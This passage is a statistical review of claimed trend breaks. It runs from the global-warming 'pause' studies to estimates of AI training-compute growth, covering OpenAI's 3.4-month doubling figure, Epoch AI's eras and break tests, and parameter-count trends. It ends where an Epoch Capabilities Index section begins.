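Cahill and colleagues therefore estimated the break dates from the data. They fitted joined straight lines to four global temperature records and gave every date the same prior probability of being a break, so 1998 had no special status. They chose the number of breaks with a score that, like AIC, penalises complexity. All four records had breaks around 1912, 1940 and 1970, and attempts to fit a fourth break failed. Forcing an extra break at 1998 or 2001 hardly changed the fitted lines. Leaving out the last two years of data, 2013 and 2014, did not change the conclusion.

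Cahill and colleagues had a physical reason to use joined lines. The oceans and land store so much heat that global temperature can't jump suddenly, though its rate of change can. AI trends have no similar constraint.

They also checked whether the method could detect a pause by replacing the data after 1998 in one record with simulated temperatures that had no trend. They repeated this 100 times, and the method found a break after 1998 in 92% of the cases, so it probably would have detected a complete halt. A partial slowdown would have been harder to detect.

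Risbey and colleagues (2018) tested whether claims of a pause in global warming were reasonable when people made them, using the versions of the temperature records available at the time. They fitted both trend lines that joined at the start of the supposed pause and lines that broke there, and compared results with and without a correction for how the start date was chosen. They found little or no evidence of a pause in either the old or the current data, and attributed the impression of one to biases in the earlier records combined with incomplete testing. AI trends are open to the same problem because organisations revise their scores and task sets.

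The years 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a heat record in most data sets, and some people then saw an acceleration instead of a slowdown. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, found that the streak was not in itself statistical evidence of an acceleration, and that no significant slowdown had come before it. The climate blog Variable Variability (2017) reported that a test for a break at an unknown date showed neither a pause nor a surge. ClimateChangePost's *No slowdown, no acceleration* noted that smaller changes could still be hidden in the noise.

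Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, repeated the exercise with data from 1850 to 2023 and found limited evidence of a surge. They also calculated how large a change would have to be for a test to detect it. In Lancaster University's *Global warming is happening, but not statistically ‘surging,’ new study finds*, Beaulieu stressed that an acceleration might exist without being detectable yet.

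Foster and Rahmstorf found no significant change in 2017, but in 2026 they published *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*. RealClimate (2026) discussed it alongside the 2024 study. The earlier results are consistent with an acceleration that was too small or too recent to detect at the time. But in Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*, Robert Lund, a statistician and co-author of the 2024 study, was less sure that the rate had changed. Another researcher said that scientists widely agree on a detectable acceleration, but don't know how much of the past decade's extra warming is a lasting response to human influence and how much is natural variability.

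## The 3.4-month compute doubling estimate and its revision

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Forecasters and policy analysts relied on the figure for years. Later studies estimated doubling times of 5.7 months and of more than two years. The estimates differ mostly because of the start and end dates of each series and a few very large systems that play the board game Go.

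### How OpenAI got 3.4 months

The estimate rests on 15 models, from AlexNet, an image classifier of September 2012, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing systems that DeepMind published in late 2017. Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. They left out of the fit six influential results that had needed little compute, and listed them separately. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its model used about 0.09 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is roughly 10²⁰ operations. AlphaGo Zero, four months later, used about 18,000 times as much. The fitted line therefore describes the projects that used the most compute, and compute use in AI research in general may have grown at a different pace.

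Amodei and Hernandez used the two methods that Epoch AI later adopted, counting operations or working from hardware and training time, but they usually assumed that chips ran at a third of their peak speed rather than a tenth. The two methods give 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet, and 22 and 31 for a Google program that searched for neural network designs. They aimed to be accurate within a factor of two to three, but Google's translation system required a rougher estimate. Its production version had used far more data than the published one, implying 10 to 100 times more compute, so they multiplied by 32, the geometric mean of that range.

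The headline figure can be checked from the endpoints. A 300,000-fold rise is log₂ 300,000 ≈ 18.2 doublings, which over the 61 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero gives a doubling time of 3.4 months. Using the 63 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero in December 2017 gives 3.5 months. If the 300,000 is too high or too low by a factor of three, the 61-month estimate stays between 3.1 and 3.7 months.

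The first version of the post said 3.5 months. The news site Synced reported that figure a day later in *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018). *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, quotes the original opening, which compared 3.5 months with an 18-month doubling under Moore's law, the historical growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The caption under the original chart gave 3.43 months for the fitted line. OpenAI later changed the text to 3.4 months and the Moore's law figure to two years. Since 3.43 rounds to 3.4, the change from 3.5 looks like a rounding correction and not a new estimate.

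OpenAI gave no interval for the doubling time, but its published numbers allow a rough one. It shows worked compute estimates for 11 of the 15 models, and AlphaGo Zero's can be calculated from the 300,000-fold ratio. A log-linear fit to these 12, using the date each paper first appeared, gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, with a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 5.4 months.

One of the 12 is DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing system of December 2013. It used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet had a year earlier, so it hardly fits the rule that models should have used a lot of compute for their time. It lies far below the line in the early years, which makes the line steeper. Leaving out either DQN or AlphaGo Zero lengthens the doubling time to between 3.6 and 3.7 months, and leaving out both lengthens it to 4.1 months.

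The pace within the window was also very uneven. Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from December 2015, used about 56 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is 5.8 doublings in 39 months, or one every 6.7 months. The other 12.4 doublings, up to AlphaGo Zero, took 22 months, or one every 1.8 months. Amodei and Hernandez fitted one line to the window, although they described such stages. Between 2014 and 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 chips because adding more brought diminishing returns, and then new methods let researchers spread training over many more. A second line starting in December 2015 would fit better, but anyone adding it now would be choosing the break date after seeing the data.

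### The line after 2018

In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) added newer models to OpenAI's chart. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times between 2015 and 2018. A model on OpenAI's trend line in April 2021 would have needed roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which Lyzhov estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

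This was a fairer test than most in this field, because OpenAI's line existed before the models Lyzhov compared with it. It shows that the line forecast badly, but it is much weaker evidence for how fast compute grew after 2018. Epoch AI summarised Lyzhov's result as a doubling time of more than two years, based on GPT-3 using only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That comparison starts from a high point near the end of OpenAI's series. Including AlphaGo Zero steepened OpenAI's line, and starting from it flattens the later trend, much as starting in the warm year of 1998 flattened the later temperature trend.

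Starting every comparison at AlexNet removes the problem at one end and leaves only the choice of end date:

| Last model | Date | Compute relative to AlexNet | Months since AlexNet | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2 | December 2015 | 56 times | 39 | 6.7 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 300,000 times | 61 | 3.4 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 670,000 times | 92 | 4.8 months |
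| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 43 million times | 126 | 5.0 months |

The table implies a ratio of 2.2 between GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero, not 1.5, because estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute differ. The rows' doubling times fall in the same order with either estimate. A study that stopped at AlphaGo Zero would find the fastest growth of the four rows.

Because so few models were at the top, a single estimate could also decide whether the trend had ended. In the comments under Lyzhov's post, a reader cited an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, which would have kept the trend roughly on track. Lyzhov had estimated 2 × 10²³, about the same as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov thought the higher number came from misreading a DeepMind blog post to mean that each of 600 agents had trained for 14 days, when they had shared that time between them. Another reader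 then objected that Lyzhov had confused chips with the boards that hold them, and that the right figure was 6 × 10²². The highest estimate was 40 times the lowest.

### Epoch AI's split at December 2017

Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022, much longer than OpenAI's 3.4 months. To find out why, it cut its data at December 2017, where OpenAI's had ended, and ran the fits with and without the "large-scale" models, which seemed to split off from the main trend around 2015. The doubling times are in months, with 95% intervals in brackets.

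| Period | All models | Large-scale models left out | Large-scale models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5), from September 2015 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) |
| Whole period | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2), from September 2015 |

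Epoch AI's 31 models from the years OpenAI studied give a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the 3.4 months OpenAI got from 15 models. OpenAI's estimate was thus a reasonable description of that period. Epoch AI's web summary mentions its much larger dataset when contrasting the two results, but the estimate changed because Epoch AI added four more years, and doubling the number of models within the same years had barely changed it.

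The 5.7 months for the whole period is slower than both of its parts, at 3.7 and 4.5 months. This looks like a mistake, but it follows from a drop in level between them. The fitted line for the earlier period climbs from 10¹⁶ to 10²¹ FLOP. The line for the later period starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, 20 times lower, and climbs to 10²³. A single line has to pass through both groups, so its slope depends mostly on how far the middle of one group is from the middle of the other:

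1. The earlier line is at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at its midpoint, in spring 2015.
2. The later line is at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP at its midpoint, in January 2020.
3. The difference is 2.85 OOMs in 4.7 years, or about 0.6 OOMs per year, which is a doubling time of 6 months.

If the models are spread evenly within each period, this slope between the midpoints gets about three quarters of the weight in the pooled fit, and the two steeper slopes share the rest. With these rounded inputs, the pooled doubling time is 5.4 months, close to the 5.7 months that Epoch AI reports. An upward jump has the opposite effect, as in the invented twelve-model series.

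The evidence for a change in slope is weak, since the intervals for 3.7 and 4.5 months overlap almost completely. The evidence for a drop is slightly stronger. The R² values that Epoch AI lists imply a standard error of about 0.66 OOMs for the drop, again assuming even spacing, so a drop of 1.3 OOMs is about two standard errors from zero. One would also expect a drop if OpenAI happened to stop counting just after a few unusually large models.

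### One trend that slowed, or two trends

Epoch AI considers two explanations. Training compute may have followed a single trend, doubling about every four months until December 2017 and about every five months afterwards. Alternatively, large-scale models may have broken away from the main trend in late 2015, and OpenAI's 15 models mixed the two groups. Under this second explanation, the compute used for regular models doubled at nearly the same pace throughout, every 4.5 months before December 2017 and every 4.2 months after it.

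Epoch AI tentatively prefers two trends to one. It argues that two trends better predict what happened after 2017, since Lyzhov had found that the single trend didn't continue. It also thinks a sharp change in funding explains the large models, as companies began to spend far more than earlier trends suggested.

Epoch AI cites rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. This decline fits one exceptional project at least as well as a new era of spending. Epoch AI itself asks whether AlphaGo was unique and concludes that outsiders can't easily tell.

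Splitting the data doesn't remove the slowdown either, but moves it into the large-scale group, where the doubling time went from 3.0 months before December 2017 to 8.7 months after it, with intervals that don't overlap. The drop in level also remains for regular models. Their fitted line ends the earlier period at 10²⁰ FLOP and starts the later one at 2 × 10¹⁹, five times lower, and the pooled doubling time of 5.7 months is again longer than in either period. This smaller gap in level is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

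The steady pace of the regular models results partly from how Epoch AI separated them. It first picked out the large-scale models by eye, as it did the outliers. Removing the largest models from the last years of a period flattens the slope, whatever made those models large. Here, removing them lengthened the earlier period's doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, which made the two periods look alike.

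A stronger case for two trends would need a definition of "large-scale" that doesn't refer to compute, such as one based on the type of developer or the project's budget, chosen before anyone looks at the chart. Without one, the data fit either explanation. Under both, the pace OpenAI measured did not last.

### The effect of the AlphaGo models

A simpler objection is that a couple of outliers produced the whole puzzle, so neither explanation is needed. AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used about 22 times as much compute as any model before it, and AlphaGo Zero roughly doubled that in October. Both came at the end of OpenAI's window, so they would have steepened its trend line and then made the following years look flat.

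The effect on OpenAI's own estimate is smaller than this suggests. OpenAI's list includes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero but not AlphaGo Master, and leaving AlphaGo Zero out of the 12-model fit above lengthened the doubling time by only about 0.4 months. Google's translation system, from September 2016, would by itself give an endpoint estimate of 3.5 months, although that estimate depends on the guessed factor of 32.

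The effect on the years after 2016 is larger. Epoch AI looked separately at record-setting models:

| Period and selection | Models | Doubling time (95% interval) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2016 | 7 | 7.2 months (3.1 to 11.9) | 0.81 |
| 2016 to 2022, all records | 7 | 8.5 months (2.3 to 19.3) | 0.66 |
| 2016 to 2022, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 9 | 7.5 months (6.1 to 7.1, as printed) | 0.93 |

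Leaving out the two AlphaGo systems raises the number of records from seven to nine, because five of the original records remain and four later models become records. Those four make up nearly half of the new list, an example of the weakness of record-only trends described earlier.

Epoch AI's text and table disagree in two places. The text gives a doubling time of one year with the AlphaGo models included, but the table gives 8.5 months. The last interval must contain a misprint, because its upper end of 7.1 months is below both the estimate and the bootstrap median of 7.6. The first discrepancy matters for the conclusion. If 8.5 months is right, the doubling time with the AlphaGo models is close to the earlier period's 7.2 months, and the slowdown among record-setters is small. If one year is right, the slowdown is substantial and the two models account for most of it. Either way, excluding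 them makes the trend after 2016 faster, whereas excluding AlphaGo Zero from OpenAI's window makes the trend slower.

### What people did with the figure

Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. They saw room for several more years of growth but expected cost to limit it eventually. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, went further and used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence could plausibly come soon. Garfinkel replied that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. He compared AI with drug research, where spending has grown exponentially but progress has only been steady.

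Carey (2018) extrapolated the 3.5-month version within two months of its publication and found that experiments would quickly become unaffordable, which implied that the trend would have to end.

In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the 3.4-month doubling trend and estimated its cost at the rates Google charged for its AI chips. A model on the trend would have cost over $450 million to train at the end of 2021. By May 2023 the cost would pass the $13 billion spent on the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 it would pass US GDP. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027. By the end of 2025, training one model would also require every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would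 break within two or three years at the latest.

Lohn and Musser were inconsistent about whether the 3.4-month doubling had already ended. They wrote that it had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but later that GPT-3 fell below the trend line, with about 3,600 petaflop/s-days against a predicted 20,000. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because models in the 12-model fit typically scatter around the line by about 1.1 orders of magnitude, a factor of 13, and GPT-3 was only 5.5 times below it. One model at that distance could neither confirm the trend nor show that it had ended.

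By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, training compute had clearly fallen below Lohn and Musser's trend line. The line was then at about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 90 times GPT-4's estimated compute. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest runs of 2024 used perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and by the end of that year the line was more than 400 times higher than that.

Epoch AI judged that many analyses built on OpenAI's figure had overstated the pace of compute growth by about a factor of two. Because the error compounds, assuming a doubling time of 3.4 months instead of 6 would overstate compute about 40,000-fold over ten years.

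Compute growth continued after the flat stretch that followed AlphaGo Zero. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes compute for the largest models as still climbing in the 2020s, but more slowly. Epoch AI's later estimate amounts to a doubling every five to six months. Lohn and Musser had correctly expected the trend to slow rather than end abruptly.

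## Epoch AI's division of compute history into eras

When OpenAI published its 3.4-month doubling trend, Amodei and Hernandez also divided the chart by eye into four rough eras. Before 2012, researchers seldom trained on graphics chips (GPUs). From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs and 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days of compute. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs and 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. In 2016 and 2017, new training methods and specialised chips raised the limit on compute again.

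In a 2019 addendum, Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI reduced the four eras to two. They added ten older results, starting with the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1959, and found that compute doubled about every two years up to 2012 and every 3.4 months from then on. The boundary falls where the older list ends and the original list begins, so any difference in how people chose the two lists would also appear as a change in 2012. The older estimates are also rougher, because Sastry and colleagues aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

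### The start of deep learning

In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, the researchers behind Epoch AI, collected data on 123 milestone systems and proposed three eras of compute history. They reported 95% bootstrap intervals.

| Era | Models | Doubling time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022, without the largest models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
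| Large-scale models, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

Epoch AI starts the deep learning era in 2010, though many histories start it in 2012 with AlexNet. It chose the earlier date because researchers were already training large models on GPUs by then, several deep networks had achieved highly competitive results, and speech-recognition groups were moving to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. Because these reasons come from the history of the field and not the compute chart, the date is easier to defend than one chosen where the trend line seems to bend.

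Moving the boundary to 2012 changes the doubling times only slightly, from 5.6 to 5.7 months after the boundary and from 21.3 to 19.6 months before it. The move affects only seven models, so it's a weak check. It shows that the exact year is unimportant, but not that there was a break.

The size of the change is better evidence. The slope rose from about 0.17 to 0.65 OOMs per year, a difference of roughly ten standard errors if the bootstrap intervals are right. Even if correlated residuals made the true standard error three times as large, the difference would still be about 3.5 standard errors, above Andrews's 5% threshold of about 3.1 for a change in slope at an unknown date.

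It is much less clear whether growth changed suddenly. Epoch AI saw no noticeable discontinuity around 2010, and 19 models spread over 58 years provide little information about the shape of the early trend. In its 2024 update, Epoch AI noted that the difference in growth before and after 2010 could also reflect smooth acceleration, which can easily be mistaken for a break.

### A group picked for being large

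Epoch AI set the second boundary differently. It picked the large-scale models by eye, then looked for a rule that would reproduce its choices. The rule uses a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a model's log compute exceeds the average for models published within two years of it. Models with a Z-score of 0.76 or more counted as large-scale.

A rule like this finds a high group in any data. Suppose all models belong to a single group, normally distributed around one rising line. At any time, about 22% of them will have a Z above 0.76. These models lie on average 1.34 standard deviations above the line, and the rest lie on average 0.38 below it. The rule has therefore split one group into two whose averages are 1.7 standard deviations apart.

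Epoch AI's data look much like this invented case:

- It classed 19 of its 79 models from 2016 to 2022 as large-scale, which is 24%.
- Its R² for one line through all 79 implies a scatter of about 1.4 OOMs, if the models are evenly spaced in time. A single group would then split into two about 2.4 OOMs apart. The two fitted lines are 3.1 OOMs apart in 2016 and 1.5 in 2022, or 2.3 on average.
- Removing the top models should lower the rest by about half an OOM. The line for all models starts at 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2016, and the line without the large-scale ones starts at 3 × 10¹⁸, which is half an OOM lower.

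A single group would not explain why the gap narrows. The AlphaGo systems near the start of the period probably account for part of the narrowing, and with so few large models the rest could be noise.

The rule also determines the date of the supposed split, because Epoch AI applied the high threshold only from that date onwards. A model from 2013 could not count as large-scale, however much more compute it used than its contemporaries. Applying the threshold to every year would show whether the share of models above it, or their distance from the others, changed around 2015.

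Epoch AI took the steady pace of the regular-scale models before and after 2016 as a sign that the large-scale models followed a separate trend. But if a moving threshold removes about the same share of models each year, the slope of the rest stays nearly the same, so the regular-scale models would show the same steady pace even if all the models belonged to one group.

### Checks and doubts

The table gives Epoch AI's results for 2016 to 2022 with lower thresholds. The intervals are again 95%.

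| Z threshold | Large-scale models | Their doubling time | Regular-scale models | Their doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months (7.6 to 21.9) | 63 | 6.0 months (4.6 to 8.5) |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months (7.8 to 19.5) | 57 | 6.0 months (4.6 to 8.6) |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months (8.3 to 22.1) | 51 | 6.7 months (4.9 to 9.9) |

The number of models in each row is more informative than the doubling times. Lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 moves 12 of the 83 models into the large-scale group, whereas a bell curve would have about six in that range. If large-scale models were a distinct category, few models should lie near the boundary. Epoch AI names 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2.

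The trend was similar in every field except games, which showed no consistent trend. Compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision systems, every 4.8 months for language and every 6.8 months for a mixed group of smaller fields. The similarity supports the overall pace since 2010 but has little bearing on the large-scale group.

Sevilla and colleagues described their choice of large-scale models as intuitive and justified only afterwards, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction between these and other models. They thought the slower growth of large-scale models might be noise, in which case it would need no further explanation, but they also suggested four possible causes: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large clusters, limits on budgets, and models that companies never disclosed.

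The study contains no formal test for a break, even in its eight appendices. Throughout, Epoch AI fits a separate line to each period and gives bootstrap intervals. It never compares one line with two using an F-test or BIC, and it does not correct for having seen the chart before choosing the boundaries. The lack of a test hardly matters for 2010, because the change is so large, but it matters much more for the large-scale era.

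### Breaks in the number of parameters

Sevilla and two colleagues had earlier looked for breaks in parameter counts. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* covers 139 systems from 1952 to 2021 and reports no discontinuity around 2011 and 2012 in any field, although the authors thought the data too thin to be certain. They concluded that deep learning was a continuation of existing growth that had finally overtaken other methods. When they analyzed compute a year later, they started a new era at almost the same date. Both results could be right, since developers can raise compute without adding parameters by training a model on more data.

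For language models, the 2021 study did report a break between 2016 and 2018. The doubling time had been 18 to 24 months since 2000. After the break it was 4 to 8 months according to the study's summary, but 3 to 5 months according to its list of findings. The researchers estimated the slopes by eye and called the evidence weak.

In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) fitted lines to data on 238 models. They found that parameter counts doubled every 39.1 months from 1952 to 2018 and every 4.2 months from 2018 to 2022. They thought the acceleration came later than in compute because the field had shifted towards language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use. If so, part of the acceleration reflects a change in the kinds of models people were building, though language models also grew faster than before.

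Villalobos and colleagues fitted two separate lines to the models after 2018 because their chart seemed to show two clusters, one below 20 billion parameters and one above 70 billion. Model size doubled every 8 months among the 102 smaller models, and the 27 larger ones had no trend (R² = 0.00). The researchers warned that splitting a small sample by both time and size risks overfitting, or fitting the noise.

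The fixed limit of 20 billion also makes the growth of the smaller models look slower. It excluded almost no models in 2018, but by 2022 it cut off the top of the range. The Z-score rule, by contrast, moved upwards with the field. Some of the difference between 4.2 and 8 months would therefore appear even if there were only one trend.

Villalobos and colleagues ran a simulation to test the gap between the clusters, not the 2018 break. They fitted one exponential trend with random scatter to all 238 models and generated 10,000 artificial data sets with the same dates. In each, they measured the widest gap between two groups of at least ten models. They put the chance of a gap as wide as the real one at about 10⁻⁵, which must involve some extrapolation, since even one such gap in 10,000 runs would give 10⁻⁴. For language models alone, the chance was 0.02.

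The simulation also assumes a constant growth rate from 1952 to 2022, while the same study argues that growth sped up sharply in 2018. A low probability under that assumption might mean that the gap is real, or only that the assumed trend is wrong. New models had already narrowed the gap from one OOM to 0.54 OOMs by 2022, and Villalobos and colleagues expected it to disappear within a couple of years. They knew of models inside the gap, such as a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, but their data set included only the largest model from each paper.

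This series would be hard to continue today. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose theirs. This plateau may therefore only reflect which companies still publish their counts.

### Epoch AI's formal test in 2024

By 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 two years earlier. In 2022, its researchers expected a larger sample to shorten the recent doubling time because it would include more small experiments. Instead, estimated growth slowed slightly, from 4.4-fold to 4.1-fold a year, but the prediction was hard to test because the new data also covered two more years.

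The update replaced the Z-score rule with the top-ten definition of frontier models. This change affected the estimated growth rate more than the choice of ten as the cut-off did. On the same data from 2010 to May 2024, the old definition gives growth of 3.7-fold a year and the new one gives 5.3-fold. Any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gives between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold.

Epoch AI also tested for changes of pace, which it had not done in 2022. It compared a single exponential with three alternatives: a hinge, two free lines, and a hyperbola, which speeds up continuously. For the hinge and the two free lines, it chose the break date with the lowest BIC. It also used tenfold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits each curve to nine tenths of the AI models and measures its error on the remaining tenth. In the table, a negative BIC difference favours a break.

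| Models | BIC difference, hinge | BIC difference, two free lines | Error of one line, hinge, two free lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | +6.2 | +9.5 | 3.27, 3.27, 3.28 |
| Top ten | −37.9 | −44.2 | 0.74, 0.63, 0.60 |
| Top ten without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | −20.9 | −19.2 | 0.53, 0.51, 0.54 |
| Top ten language models | −14.9 | −15.5 | 0.51, 0.42, 0.44 |

For notable models, a single trend line was enough to fit the data since 2010. The chi-squared tests that Epoch AI ran alongside BIC gave p-values of 0.011 for the hinge and 0.008 for two free lines. These look significant, but the tests don't correct for Epoch AI's search for the break date. The statistic for two free lines is about 13.8, barely above Kurozumi's 5% threshold of 13.70 for a trend with a searched date, so the evidence is borderline at best. Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't rule out an acceleration.

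At the frontier, the test strongly favoured a break around 2018, after which growth slowed. Both the evidence for this break and the growth rate since then, 4.2-fold a year in Epoch AI's summary, depend on the two AlphaGo systems. Allowing a break cuts the cross-validation error by up to 19% when they are included, but when they are excluded the hinge cuts it by 4% and two free lines increase it slightly. Epoch AI kept a single line for Google DeepMind's models, where BIC favoured a break but cross-validation did not. Applying the same standard to the frontier would make the slowdown look much less certain.

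The top-ten rule may have produced part of the slowdown. Epoch AI had only a few models per year in the early 2010s, and most new ones were large enough to enter the top ten. Later, with dozens of releases a year, only the largest did. The frontier series therefore started near a typical model and climbed towards the upper edge of the field, which would make it grow faster at first and then slow down. From 2010 to June 2020, Epoch AI measured growth of 6.9-fold a year at the frontier and 3.2-fold for notable models, so the gap between them did widen. Companies' rising budgets for flagship models would also have widened it. Applying the top-ten rule to a simulated steady trend with the real release dates could show how much the rule contributes.

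The comparison also lacked a curve that slows down gradually. The only smooth alternative was the hyperbola, which bends the other way and fitted the frontier far worse than one line. The 2018 break may therefore have fitted best because the alternatives were poor. Epoch AI tentatively suggested that developers in the early 2010s could expand quickly because they were using much less hardware than was available, until runs beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters. This explanation would suit a gradual change as well as a sudden one.

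Language models showed a similar pattern. Their compute grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but growth among the ten largest slowed to about 5-fold a year around mid-2020. Epoch AI thinks language models started from a low base and their growth slowed once they caught up with the largest models in other fields.

As a final check, Epoch AI projected forwards from GPT-3. Growth of 4-fold to 5-fold a year predicts 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and the estimate is 2 × 10²⁵. However, the data Epoch AI used to derive those rates already included GPT-4. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have had to choose between growth rates of 3.2-fold and 6.9-fold a year, which predict about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between these predictions, but they differ by nearly a factor of nine.

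### Growth since 2020, with little disclosure

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5-fold a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. This series uses the top five models at each time, while Epoch AI's current documentation defines frontier models as the top ten. The choice seems to matter little, because in a study of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI found no significant difference in slope between the top 5, 10 and 15. It also found similar results for start years from 2017 to 2019.

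Epoch AI's compute estimates have become less direct. When a developer reports neither a model's size nor its training hardware, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's benchmark performance. This is reasonable, but it can distort a test for a trend break. If developers learn to get better scores from the same compute, the method will overestimate their compute and could show an acceleration that didn't happen. Using these estimates to test whether more compute explains faster progress on benchmarks would also be circular.

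In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold for annual growth in training compute since 2020. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute of the largest known run grew 4.3-fold a year, which is within that interval. But if growth had continued at 5-fold a year from Grok 4, the record would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026.

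There are several possible reasons why no larger run is on record. The summary may be out of date, since it names a different largest data centre from the November page. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing enough to estimate their compute. Growth may also have paused. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that the scaling of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, paused after OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It attributes the pause to a chip shortage and cheaper ways of improving models, and reports that Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to resume the trend.

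Growth in training compute could slow later. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that compute has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, while training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Runs much longer than a year seem unlikely under current conditions. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year, doubling every 6.8 months instead of every 5.3. In the hypothetical field with ten releases a year, it would take nearly four years of data for the new slope to differ from the old one by two standard errors.

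Chip supply is also growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. If the largest training runs kept growing 5-fold a year, their size relative to a quarter's chip sales would double every year. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the trends in compute will probably continue through 2030.

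The change in chip sales is itself a claimed trend break, with 2023 on one side. Quarterly data provide only about four points for that year, when sales were surging after the release of ChatGPT and Nvidia's H100 chip. Starting the second period right after the surge makes the slowdown look like a change in trend, but the surge could equally have been a temporary departure from a steadier trend.

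### What became of the three eras

Epoch AI still uses the first boundary, 2010. In September 2025, it estimated in *Data on AI Models* that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, the same rate as in the 2022 study. All later estimates are well above the growth rate before 2010, but Epoch AI has left open whether the change was sudden.

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis no longer treats the large-scale era as a separate trend. The only bend it found at the frontier was a slowdown around 2018, not a new trend from 2015. Epoch AI now directs readers of its summary of the 2022 study to the 2024 article for the latest results.

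Epoch AI now uses the term "large-scale" differently, for any model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a fixed threshold that also appears in some AI regulation. When the 2022 study ended, the trend line for regular-scale models was at 2 × 10²² FLOP. At 4.4-fold growth a year, a typical notable model would have passed the large-scale threshold in early 2023.

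## The April 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 points a year before. An algorithm chose the date of the break, whereas Epoch AI's 2022 study of compute had set the boundaries between eras by judgement. Epoch AI compared the fit with a break to a single straight line. It also published every model's score, so anyone can repeat the fit and see which models the break depends on.

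### From 149 models to one date

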